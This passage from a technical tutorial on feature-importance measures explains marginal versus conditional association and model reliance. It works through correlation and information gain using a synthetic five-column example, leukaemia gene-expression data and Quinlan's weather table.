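# Feature-importance methods for machine learning: correlation, information gain, permutation importance, LASSO and attention weights compared

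## What a feature-importance score measures, and an example with a known answer

A feature-importance score is a number that measures how much one input matters in a prediction problem. The data are usually in a table, with one row per case (a patient, a day, a house) and one column per measurement. One column is the target, the quantity or class label to predict, and the others are the features. When the data are texts, each token (a word or piece of a word) is a feature.

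A learning algorithm takes training data, rows whose targets are known, and returns a fitted model, a fixed rule that turns a row's features into a prediction. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For numerical targets it is usually the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. Flexible models can memorise their training rows, so analysts compute the loss on held-out data, rows not used in training. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, tell users to check this loss before computing any importance, because a feature that matters little to a bad model could matter a great deal to a good one.

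People want these scores for different reasons. Some want to keep fewer columns. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives the aims of doing so as better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Others have a finished model and need to know which features it relies on. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, asked this about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. They could not inspect the model, so they fitted models that imitate its scores and measured how much any accurate imitation could depend on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. A third group cares little about any model and wants to learn which measurements are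 associated with an outcome, such as a disease or the number of bicycle rentals.

Correlation measures how closely the relationship between a feature and the target follows a straight line. Information gain measures how much splitting the data on one feature reduces uncertainty about a class label. Permutation importance measures how much a fitted model's loss rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients count as important. Attention weights are the shares, between 0 and 1, that tokens receive in the weighted averages inside certain neural networks.

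Two importance measures can easily rank the features of the same table differently. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features. They scored the features by permutation importance and by leave-one-out importance, which is the rise in loss when one removes a feature and retrains the model. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data made the top six on both lists, but in different orders. The forest predicted well, with an R² of 0.90 on test data, so a bad model did not cause the disagreement. Both calculations were correct, and the orders differed because the two scores measure different things.

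### Marginal association, conditional association and model reliance

Marginal association is the relationship between a feature and the target, ignoring all other features. It is absent when the target has the same distribution whatever the feature's value. Conditional association is the information a feature adds about the target when the other features are already known. Model reliance is how much the accuracy of one particular fitted model depends on the feature. Marginal and conditional association are properties of the population the rows come from, so they exist whether or not anyone trains a model. None of the three shows whether a feature causes the target.

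For the two kinds of association, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give formulas that refer to the best possible model. Write R(S) for the lowest loss that any model could reach with only the features in the set S, and R(∅) for the loss of the best constant guess. Then, for a feature j:

- marginal importance = R(∅) − R(j alone)
- conditional importance = R(all features except j) − R(all features)

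They recommend marginal importance for screening columns or judging whether a cheap measurement is useful by itself, and conditional importance for deciding whether one more measurement is worth collecting. A doctor with a panel of blood markers might use marginal importance to find which markers are associated with the disease, and conditional importance to decide whether the laboratory has to run a particular test when the other results are already on file.

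The formulas depend on the loss. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the target, so a feature affects R(S) only if it carries information about that average. A feature that affects only the target's spread, not its average, gets an importance of zero even though it is associated with the target.

Model reliance is a property of a fitted model. Fisher and colleagues define it as the model's expected loss after scrambling a feature, divided by its expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles. Most software computes permutation importance as the difference between the same two losses. Fisher and colleagues are mainly concerned that many models may predict almost equally well but rely on different features, so an important feature in one good model can be unimportant in another. They therefore propose reporting the lowest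 and highest reliance among models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, add an intermediate target, the reliance of a learning algorithm, estimated by training it repeatedly on different samples of rows and averaging the results.

In the following example, there are three different answers to how important shoe size is. *Party on!* (Strobl, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2009) uses an artificial table of 200 schoolchildren, with reading score as the target and three features: age, whether the child is a native speaker, and shoe size. Older children read better and have bigger feet, but shoe size has no effect of its own in the simulation.

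Reading score and shoe size rise together, so their marginal association is strong. Their conditional association is zero, because among children of the same age shoe size carries no information about reading. How much a model relies on shoe size depends on the model. A linear regression can recover the true coefficients, including the zero for shoe size. A random forest of 50 trees used shoe size partly as a substitute for age. Its permutation importance was 74.5 for age, 18.0 for shoe size and 12.6 for native speaker, so shoe size, which has no effect, ranked above native speaker, which does have one. When Strobl and her co-authors shuffled shoe sizes only among children who were alike on the features that correlate with shoe size, the importance of shoe size fell to 1.1, compared with 11.2 for native speaker.

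The conditional answer holds only for this table. Without the age column, shoe size would become a useful predictor, because no other column indicates a child's age. Any claim that a feature "adds nothing" depends on which other columns are in the table.

### Correlated features and interactions

If the features are independent and their effects add up, marginal and conditional importance under squared error are equal, which removes much of the difficulty in interpreting a score. In real data, features often depend on each other and their effects often interact.

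Two features are correlated when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, or consistently with low ones. If the correlation is strong enough that one can largely stand in for the other, a feature can have a marginal association with the outcome, meaning one measured without accounting for other features, only because it is correlated with a feature that matters. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes an investigation of hospitals in which death rates went along with rates of complication after surgery. The relation disappeared once the investigators took severity of illness into account, since hospitals that treat many serious cases have more complications and more deaths.

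A near copy of a predictive feature also lowers that feature's conditional association with the target. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of two identical columns and a target equal to their average. Each column has zero conditional association with the target because the other contains the same information. An analyst who deleted every column with a conditional score of zero would delete both and lose all ability to predict the target.

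A model can rely on a feature that has neither marginal nor conditional association with the target. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a feature *a* and its noisy copy *b* were unrelated to the target, but a linear model with added product terms learned the expression 0.36·*a* − 0.36·*b*. The two parts cancel on ordinary rows, and the model explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data. When the researchers shuffled one of the two columns, the parts no longer cancelled and the loss rose.

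Giving credit to a near copy is not always a fault, though. In genetic association studies, correlation between markers may help researchers find the variant that matters. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, a simulation study from 2010, therefore concludes that whether the extra credit is a bias or a benefit depends on the application.

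The other departure is interaction, an effect that two or more features have together and none of them has alone. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a maternity hospital to explain how interaction differs from correlation. The target is whether the staff assess the health of a fetus correctly. Good ultrasound devices help only where someone is trained to use them, so devices and training interact. Clean floors correlate with trained staff because both reflect the hospital's standards, but floors and training don't interact, because training has the same effect whether the floors are clean or dirty. Features can also interact strongly when they are independent of each other.

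In the hospital example, training still has some effect without the devices, since a good physician can listen to the heartbeat. In a pure interaction, no feature is predictive on its own. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the target, but knowing both determines it completely. Each coin therefore has zero marginal association with the target and the maximum possible conditional association. Correlated features typically show the opposite pattern, with high marginal association and little or no conditional association.

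Marginal and conditional importance can both understate how much the same feature matters to the target. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen take a target equal to the product of two independent standard normal features, Z and W, plus noise, and add a proxy Q whose correlation with Z is ρ. All three features have zero marginal importance. Their conditional importances are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. With ρ = 0.9, adding Q cuts the conditional importance of Z to 0.19, although Z matters to the target as much as W.

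### The five-column example

To compare measures it helps to have a table where the right answers are known in advance. The five-column example keeps the near copy and the interaction in separate columns, so that an odd score can be traced to one or the other. The target follows the rule

Y = X1 + X3·X4 + noise

and the columns are these:

- X1 and X2 are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9. X2 does not appear in the rule.
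- X3 and X4 are fair coins with the values +1 and −1.
- X5 is a column of random numbers.
- The noise has mean 0 and variance 2.

The variables and the noise are independent of one another, except for the link between X1 and X2. The variance of Y is therefore 4, with 1 from X1, 1 from the product X3·X4 and 2 from the noise. The best constant guess has a mean squared error of 4, and no model can get below 2.

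X2 is a near copy of X1. It can be written as 0.9·X1 plus a random remainder that has no bearing on Y, so it adds nothing to a model that already has X1. Without X1, however, X2 is nearly as good a predictor. The best guess of X1 from X2 is 0.9·X2, and the error of that guess has a variance of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A model that replaces X1 with 0.9·X2 and gets the rest of the rule right has a mean squared error of 2.19, against 2 for the true rule.

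X3 and X4 are the two coins again, now coded as +1 and −1. The product X3·X4 equals X4 when X3 is +1 and −X4 when X3 is −1, and in both cases it is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Y therefore has the same distribution for either value of X3, and by symmetry for either value of X4, so no method that examines one column at a time can detect them, however much data it has. Knowing both gives the product exactly and reduces the error variance by 1, as much as knowing X1 does.

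A measure of marginal association should therefore pick out X1 and X2, and a measure of conditional association should pick out X1, X3 and X4. Reliance depends on the model, so the table gives it for three models, with each model's mean squared error in brackets.

| Column | Marginal association | Conditional association | Reliance of x1 + x3·x4 (2.00) | Reliance of ½·x1 + ½·x2 + x3·x4 (2.05) | Reliance of x1 (3.00) |
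|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X2 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| X3 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| X4 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| X5 | no | no | no | no | no |

As the number of rows grows, a plain linear regression on the five columns approaches the model x1, because it can add weighted columns but cannot multiply them. It therefore misses the interaction between X3 and X4. A reliance score of zero for those two columns would describe that model correctly but would be misleading about the data.

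The model that splits its weight between X1 and X2 is harder to distinguish from the true rule. Its loss is 0.05 higher, and the standard error of that difference on 200 held-out rows is also about 0.05, so an analyst comparing the two on such a sample would often be unable to tell which one follows the rule. A high reliance score for X2 would be accurate for the split model but wrong for the true rule.

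## Correlation: genes that tell two leukaemias apart

Correlation is the easiest of the five measures to apply to a table with thousands of columns, because it scores each column separately. A well-known example from cancer research is distinguishing acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), which starts in the precursors of lymphoid cells, from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), which starts in the precursors of myeloid cells. Doctors use different drugs for each, and cure rates fall markedly when a patient gets the treatment meant for the other form. In the 1990s no single test was enough to make the diagnosis, so an experienced specialist had to weigh the results of several.

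In 1999 Golub, Slonim and colleagues, in *Molecular Classification of Cancer*, tried to tell the two forms of leukaemia apart from gene activity alone. They took bone marrow samples from 38 patients at diagnosis, 27 with ALL and 11 with AML. They used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once, to get an expression level for 6,817 genes in each sample. This gives a table with 38 rows and 6,817 features, and the target is the type of leukaemia.

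For each gene they computed

score = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the gene's log expression in one class, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the same for the other class. The score is far from zero when the class means lie far apart relative to the scatter within each class. Its sign shows which class has the higher expression. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it has no upper limit.

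With so many genes, some will score well by luck. To find out how many, the researchers shuffled the ALL and AML labels among the patients 400 times and rescored the genes each time. With the true labels, 709 genes scored above 0.30 in the direction of ALL, compared with a median of 173 for shuffled labels. In the direction of AML, 711 genes scored above 0.28, compared with a median of 136. Roughly 1,100 genes correlated with leukaemia type more strongly than expected by chance. The counts from shuffled labels varied a lot because the activity of genes rises and falls in groups, so a random labelling that matches one gene tends to match its whole group. About one shuffle in a hundred produced as many as 709 genes in the direction of ALL.

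The researchers then built a predictor from 50 genes, the 25 with the strongest scores in each direction. For a new patient, each gene contributes a vote equal to its score times the distance between the patient's expression level and the midpoint of the two class means. The predictor assigns the patient to the class with the larger vote total, but only if the margin exceeds 30% of all votes.

They first tested the predictor by cross-validation, leaving out one patient at a time, choosing the 50 genes afresh using the other 37 patients' data, and classifying the patient left out. Otherwise, the left-out patient's data would have influenced the choice of genes used to classify that patient. The predictor classified 36 of the 38 patients, all correctly, and left two uncertain. Of 34 new patients, it classified 29, all correctly, and left five uncertain.

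The exact list of genes mattered little. Predictors with 10 to 200 genes made no errors in cross-validation, and *A Population Proportion approach for ranking differentially expressed genes* reports classifying 33 of the 34 new patients correctly with only six genes. Many of the 50 genes therefore carried overlapping information, and ranking genes one at a time does not remove that overlap.

The first 38 patients present another problem, because all the ALL samples came from children treated at one cancer institute, and all the AML samples came from adults, through another group's cell bank. A gene whose activity depends on age, or on how a bank handles its samples, could score well even if it is unrelated to the type of leukaemia. The 34 new samples help separate age from leukaemia type, since ten of them came from children with AML. Only five of the 34 were uncertain, so the predictor must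 have classified at least five of those ten correctly. Age is therefore unlikely to explain the predictor's overall success, but it could still account for the rank of particular genes.

### Pearson's r, Spearman's rank correlation and the F-test

The standard measure of correlation is Pearson's coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the feature and target values in row i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the target's variance that a straight-line fit explains. It also works for two classes coded as 0 and 1. For a gene with equal scatter in both classes, a score of 0.30 in the leukaemia table corresponds to an r of about 0.26.

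Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks, which are the values' positions in sorted order. It measures how consistently the target rises or falls with the feature, whether or not the relation is a straight line. If x is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y is x³, Pearson's r is 0.94 and Spearman's is exactly 1. Using ranks also limits the influence of a single extreme value.

The F-test asks whether a correlation is larger than chance would produce. For a numerical target and one feature, F is the variation that the line explains, divided by the unexplained variation per degree of freedom, of which there are n − 2 for n rows. Since the line explains a share r² of the variation and leaves 1 − r²,

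F = (n − 2) · r² / (1 − r²)

For a fixed number of rows, F therefore depends only on r² and ranks the features in the same order as the absolute value of r. The scikit-learn function *f_regression* computes r for every column, converts it to F and then to a p-value, the probability of an F at least that large if the feature and the target were unrelated. In an example in its documentation with 50 rows, two irrelevant columns have F values of 1.21 and 2.66, with p-values of 0.28 and 0.11. These F values imply correlations of about 0.16 and 0.23 in absolute value. If the target is a class label, the F-test compares the variation between the class means with the variation within the classes.

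### The correlation scores of the five-column example

In the five-column example, Y = X1 + X3·X4 + noise, and Y has a standard deviation of 2. The covariance of X1 with Y is 1, so r is 1/2. X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, so its covariance with Y is 0.9 and its r is 0.45. The covariance of X3 with Y is the average of X3·X3·X4, which equals the average of X4, or zero.

| Column | Part in the rule | r | r² | F on 200 rows at this r |
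|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | adds to Y | 0.50 | 0.25 | 66 |
| X2 | none, near copy of X1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 50 |
| X3 | interacts with X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X4 | interacts with X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X5 | none, random numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the values for unlimited data. In a sample of 200 rows, the correlations of the last three columns would typically differ from zero by about 0.07, and their F values would average about 1.

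All five scores correctly measure marginal association, but they are a misleading guide to the rule. X2 scores almost as high as X1 although it adds nothing once X1 is known. By a standard approximation, X2 would have the higher correlation in about one in thirty samples of 200 rows, and in about one in five samples of 38 rows, the size of the leukaemia table.

The other mistake is more serious. X3 and X4 get the same score as the random column, X5, so no cut-off can keep them and drop it. Deleting all three would raise the lowest achievable mean squared error from 2 to 3.

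Guyon and Elisseeff use a version of the two-coin example to warn against filtering out columns that look useless on their own. They also show that a feature with no marginal association can help a feature that has one, which statisticians call suppression.

Another of their examples shows the risk of removing too many correlated columns. Two features each have a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. They correlate because both follow the class, but using both still helps, because averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of √2. With equally common classes, the error rate falls from about 16% with one feature to about 8% with both. Two genes that both track leukaemia type may therefore both be worth keeping. X2 is different because it is X1 with added noise, not a second measurement of Y.

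### Curved relations and Chatterjee's coefficient

Pearson's r can be zero even when one feature determines the target completely. If X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and Y = X², then Y is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The fall on the left cancels the rise on the right, so r is exactly 0, as it is for any X that is symmetric about 0. Spearman's coefficient is also 0. The result depends on the range of the data, and if X is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 0.97. Someone who suspects a curve can add a column of squared values, but they must guess the shape in advance.

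Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed a measure that needs no such guess, written ξ (the Greek letter xi). Sort the rows by the feature, and let rᵢ be the rank of the target in the i-th row. If there are no ties,

ξ = 1 − 3 · Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

The sum adds up the jumps in the target's rank from each row to the next. If the target is a smooth function of the feature, neighbouring rows have similar targets and the jumps are small. If the two are unrelated, the jumps add up to (n² − 1)/3 on average, which makes ξ zero on average.

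In a ten-row example, X = −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and Y = X². In that order, the ranks of Y are 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The jumps between consecutive ranks add up to 17, against an average of 33 for a random order, so ξ = 1 − 17/33 = 0.48. Pearson's r is only 0.19, and it is above zero only because the values of X are not quite symmetric around zero. The largest ξ possible with ten rows is 0.73, so ξ cannot reach 1 in a small sample.

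As the number of rows grows, ξ approaches a limit between 0 and 1. Chatterjee proved that the limit is 0 only if the feature and the target are independent, and 1 only if the target is a function of the feature. He used ξ to look for genes whose activity changes over time, among 4,381 yeast genes measured at 23 time points, and compared it with four other tests that can detect curved relations. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 5%, ξ picked out 215 genes that none of the other tests did, and the activity of most of these genes rose and fell in clear cycles.

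However, ξ is weaker at detecting simple relations. In the five-column example, if the noise is normal, ξ is about 0.14 for X1 and 0.12 for X2. On 200 rows, the standard deviation of ξ is about 0.045 when there is no relation, so the value for X1 is about three standard deviations above zero. Pearson's r for the same column is about seven above. *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Shi, Drton and Han, 2020) compares ξ with three older rank-based tests that can also detect any kind of dependence. It proves that, in large samples, the older tests detect weak relations of certain kinds that the ξ test misses.

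ξ also measures only whether the feature predicts the target, not the reverse. Chatterjee computed it for 700 pairs of pea plants that Francis Galton recorded in 1875, with the pea diameters of mother and daughter plants. Pearson's r was about 0.35. ξ was about 0.11 for predicting the daughter from the mother, but 0.92 for predicting the mother from the daughter. In the table, each daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, probably because of a quirk in how someone recorded the data. *Coverage correlation (2025)* gives an example of a visually striking pattern with a ξ near zero, because the pattern does not make Y a function of X.

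For X3 and X4, ξ is 0, as is mutual information, because neither column has any marginal association with Y.

### Thousands of columns and few patients

With 6,817 genes and a p-value cut-off of 5%, about 340 genes would pass even if none were related to the target. The strongest chance correlations would also be large. If every column were random numbers, on average one of the 6,817 would reach an absolute correlation of 0.58 with 38 patients, or 0.83 with 15.

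Golub and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to predict how 15 adults with AML would respond to chemotherapy. Eight never reached remission, and seven stayed in remission for 46 to 84 months. This time the shuffling test showed no striking excess of correlated genes, and predictors with 10 to 50 genes were not very accurate. HOXA9 had the highest correlation and was more active in patients whose treatment failed. Its rank is weak evidence, since some gene would have had a high correlation anyway. The biological evidence is better, because a rare chromosome rearrangement involving HOXA9 tends to go with poor outcomes, and excess HOXA9 causes leukaemia in animals. The researchers called for larger studies.

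Guyon and Elisseeff use dice to make the same point. If the target and a feature are independent rolls of a die with Q faces, they agree in all n rows with probability (1/Q)ⁿ. For a two-class target and 15 patients, that probability is one in 32,768, but with 6,817 coin-flip features, the chance that at least one matches the target perfectly is about one in five.

They also describe a simple safeguard of adding columns of random numbers, called probes, and discarding every real feature that does not outscore them. One group used three probes, but an irrelevant column has a one in four chance of outscoring all three, so a gene table needs many more. Shuffled copies of the real columns can also serve as probes. Probes help remove features that score well by chance, but not those that score well because of a systematic difference between the groups, such as the age difference in the leukaemia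 data.

### Screening one column at a time, 2025 and 2026

Statisticians still use one-column scores to shrink very wide tables before fitting a model. They usually aim for the sure screening property, meaning that the probability of keeping every relevant column approaches 1 as the number of rows grows. *Model-free Feature Screening via Revised Chatterjee's Rank Correlation (2026)* uses a variant of ξ to screen genes for their relation to survival in breast cancer. The method finds only main effects, and the paper leaves interactions to future work.

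*Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (Sanyal and Prempeh, 2026) uses correlation between features to recover some of what simple screening misses. The method starts from the columns with the strongest marginal scores, groups each with the columns that correlate with it, and runs a selection method such as LASSO within each group. A relevant column with a weak marginal score can then be selected if it correlates with a column that has a strong one. X3 and X4 have no such neighbours, so this method would not recover them.

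On real data the gain was mixed. The researchers predicted survival in ovarian cancer and measured accuracy by the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model orders correctly by survival; guessing scores 0.5. Combined with clinical variables, the new method did best within the original data, at 0.640. On patients from a separate study, simple one-column screening followed by LASSO did best, at 0.672. When the researchers repeated the selection on five overlapping parts of the data, no gene was selected all five times.

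Scores computed one feature at a time can also guide a joint model instead of filtering its inputs. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) first fit a separate line for each feature, then fit a form of LASSO that can shrink a feature's slope or drop the feature, but cannot reverse the slope's sign. In data on 559 protein markers from 81 people, ordinary LASSO chose 12 markers and gave two of them the opposite sign from their single-feature slopes. The guided version chose nine, reversed none, and made three errors on the test samples, while ordinary LASSO made four.

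Forbidding sign changes is a mistake when a feature's true coefficient and its one-column slope have opposite signs. In a simulation, the researchers made a second feature by adding noise to the first, and gave the two features coefficients of 1 and −0.5. The second feature's one-column slope does not show its negative coefficient, and the guided model's test error was about twice that of LASSO. The researchers note that the guided model's high cross-validation error would alert a user to the failure.

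The direct way to find interactions is to score pairs of columns. In the five-column example, the product X3·X4 has a correlation of 0.5 with Y, as high as X1, and there are only ten pairs to check. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling (2025)* presents a method that scans pairs and decides from the data how many to keep. It predicted about as well as existing methods while selecting fewer interactions. The leukaemia table, though, has about 23 million pairs. With only 38 patients, one pair on average would reach an absolute correlation of about 0.76 even if there were no real relations, so a real interaction with a correlation of 0.5 could not be told apart from the chance results.

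## Information gain: the first question in a decision tree

A decision tree classifies a row through a series of questions, each about one column. Each answer determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end gives the class label. An algorithm that builds a tree from data has to pick a column for the first question, and information gain is a common score for choosing it. Like correlation, it scores each column separately, but it also works on columns whose values are words.

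*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) illustrates information gain with a table of 14 Saturday mornings. Four columns describe the weather, and the target is whether the morning suits an unnamed activity. Nine mornings are suitable and five are not.

### Entropy and the gain of Outlook

Entropy measures how uncertain the class of a randomly picked row is. If the classes have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

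H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Two equally common classes give 1 bit, and a set with only one class gives 0. For the 14 mornings,

H = −(9/14)·log₂(9/14) − (5/14)·log₂(5/14) = 0.940

The information gain of a column is this starting entropy minus the average entropy of the branches, weighted by the number of rows in each. Outlook has three branches:

- Sunny: 5 mornings, 2 of them suitable, entropy 0.971.
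- Overcast: 4 mornings, all suitable, entropy 0.
- Rain: 5 mornings, 3 of them suitable, entropy 0.971.

The weighted average is (5/14)·0.971 + (4/14)·0 + (5/14)·0.971 = 0.694, so the gain is 0.247 when calculated from unrounded values. The same steps give the other three gains.

| Column | Suitable / unsuitable mornings for each value | Entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2/3, overcast 4/0, rain 3/2 | 0.694 | 0.247 |
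| Humidity | high 3/4, normal 6/1 | 0.788 | 0.152 |
| Wind | no 6/2, yes 3/3 | 0.892 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2/2, mild 4/2, cool 3/1 | 0.911 | 0.029 |

ID3, Quinlan's program, therefore tests Outlook first and then repeats the calculation inside each branch. For the five sunny mornings, *Data Mining*, by Witten, Frank and Hall, gives a gain of 0.971 for Humidity, which is all the entropy in that branch, and 0.020 for Wind. For the five rainy mornings, Wind has a gain of 0.971. The finished tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly without using Temperature.

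Wind has little information gain on the whole table, yet it determines the class of every rainy morning. Gain computed at the top of a tree measures a feature's marginal association with the class. Further down, it measures this only among the rows that reach that branch.

### Information gain as mutual information

Mutual information measures how much two variables reveal about each other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

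The sum runs over all combinations of values. If the probabilities are the proportions in the sample, the sum equals the information gain. The fraction equals p(y | x)/p(y), so the sum splits into the starting entropy of Y minus the average entropy left once X is known. For Outlook, the five combinations that occur contribute −0.098, 0.160, 0.182, −0.021 and 0.023, which add up to 0.247 before rounding. A footnote in Quinlan's paper calls the entropy left after the split the mutual information, but that term means the gain.

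The formula is symmetric in X and Y, so Outlook and the class give the same amount of information about each other. As Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information*, mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. It can therefore detect curved relations that Pearson's r misses.

### A unique label for each day

Suppose the table gets a fifth column that numbers the mornings from 1 to 14. Splitting on it makes 14 branches with one morning each. Every branch has an entropy of 0, so the gain is 0.940, the highest possible. The column is useless for prediction, because a new morning would have a number that matches no branch.

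The label is an extreme case of a general bias toward columns with many values. Quinlan showed that splitting one value of a column into two can never lower the column's gain, and raises it unless both parts have the same class proportions. When a group of researchers built trees for a medical task, the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, had the highest gain, though specialists judged it less relevant than other columns. Missing data can also raise a column's gain. In one of Quinlan's examples, recording one entry as "unknown" raises it from 0 to 0.16 bits.

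Quinlan's remedy was the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the split information, the entropy of the column's own values. Split information grows with the number of branches. For 14 branches of one morning each, it is log₂ 14 = 3.807 bits.

| Column | Gain | Split information | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day label | 0.940 | 3.807 | 0.247 |
| Outlook | 0.247 | 1.577 | 0.156 |
| Humidity | 0.152 | 1.000 | 0.152 |
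| Wind | 0.048 | 0.985 | 0.049 |
| Temperature | 0.029 | 1.557 | 0.019 |

The label still has the highest ratio, but by a smaller margin. Its split information grows with the number of rows, so a longer table would lower its ratio. With 70 mornings in the same proportions, the label's ratio would be 0.153, just below Outlook's.

However, the gain ratio can also favour a column because its split information is tiny, so Quinlan compared ratios only among columns with at least average gain. Of the original four columns, this leaves Outlook and Humidity. With the label added, the average gain rises to 0.283 and only the label qualifies, however long the table is.

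Another program, ASSISTANT, sorts a column's values into two groups and scores the best grouping. This two-way test still favours columns with many values, although Quinlan wrote that two-way tests cannot. A column with 14 labels can be divided into two groups in 8,191 ways, and one of them separates the nine suitable mornings from the other five, again for a gain of 0.940. Witten and colleagues describe the standard fix as an ad hoc test that stops the algorithm from splitting on identifier columns.

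### Chance gains in small samples

Every column gains something by luck in a small table, because the class proportions in its branches will rarely match exactly. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the average excess as about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n)

for a column with r values, a target with s classes and n rows. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 converts it to bits. For the weather table, the excess is about 0.10 bits for Outlook and Temperature and 0.05 for Humidity and Wind. The gains of Temperature and Wind are both below what unrelated columns would average.

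The table is small enough to check this exactly, because there are only 2,002 ways to distribute the five unsuitable mornings among the 14 rows. Outlook's gain averages 0.130 bits across these arrangements and is at least 0.247 in a quarter of them, so the evidence that Outlook matters at all is weak. Quinlan's test for noisy data excludes any column whose relation to the class is not statistically significant at a level such as 99%, and it would exclude all four weather columns.

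The day label has a gain of 0.940 in every one of the 2,002 arrangements, so comparing a column's gain with its gains on shuffled classes exposes the label, which the gain ratio failed to do. Bâ's correction subtracts only 0.67 bits, leaving the label with 0.27, still the highest score in the table, because the formula assumes many rows for each combination of values. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows a related correction failing in the opposite direction. Its estimates from sparse samples averaged −1.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

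### Numerical columns

For a numerical column, a tree uses a yes-or-no question, such as whether the temperature is above 84. The algorithm sorts the distinct values, tries a threshold halfway between each neighbouring pair, and keeps the best one. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, works this way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes C4.5 as still widely used.

Choosing the best of many thresholds also produces gains by chance. Witten and colleagues give a version of the weather table with temperatures from 64 to 85. The best threshold is 84, which only separates the hottest morning from the other 13. Its gain is 0.113 bits, about four times the gain when temperature is recorded as hot, mild or cool.

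The day label also has a high gain when treated as a number. Mornings 1 and 2 were both unsuitable, so splitting at 2.5 gives a gain of 0.245, almost the same as Outlook's. Users can easily treat a label as a number by accident, because scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide says that its trees do not support categorical columns, so users have to convert them to numbers.

In *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, Quinlan corrected for the choice of threshold by subtracting log₂(N − 1)/n from the gain, where N is the number of distinct values and n the number of rows. This is the number of bits needed to state which threshold was used, divided by the number of rows. For the day number, the correction is log₂(13)/14 = 0.264, more than the gain of 0.245, so C4.5 would drop the column. Quinlan tested the change on 20 data sets with 20 columns of random values added to each. The corrected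 version had 10% lower error on average than the old one, and its trees were about a third smaller.

An analyst who only wants to rank numerical columns can skip the thresholds a tree uses and estimate each column's mutual information with the class directly. The simplest way is to divide the column into bins and count the rows of each class in each bin. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, found that small bins overestimate the information and large bins underestimate it. With one row per bin, the estimate equals the entropy of the class, as the day label's gain did. The best bin size also depended on the shape of the data, and was about 100 rows for one simulated data set of 10,000 rows and 600 for another of the same size.

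Ross's method uses distances instead of bins:

1. For a given row, find its k-th nearest neighbour in the column among rows of the same class.
2. Count how many rows of any class lie within that distance, and call the number m.
3. Compute ψ(n) − ψ(n_c) + ψ(k) − ψ(m), where n is the number of rows and n_c the number in the row's class. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm.
4. Average the results over all rows.

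Suppose a third of all rows belong to the class and k is 3. If the column were unrelated to the class, about nine rows would lie within the distance. If only six do, the class is unusually concentrated there, and the row adds to the estimate. Kraskov and colleagues had earlier developed a similar method for two numerical variables.

scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif* uses these methods with three neighbours by default. It reports nats and replaces negative estimates with zero. Unless told otherwise, it treats every column of an ordinary table as continuous, and its documentation warns that mislabelling a column's type will usually give incorrect results. Someone who codes sunny, overcast and rain as 0, 1 and 2 has to mark the column as discrete.

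### Two columns that are informative only together

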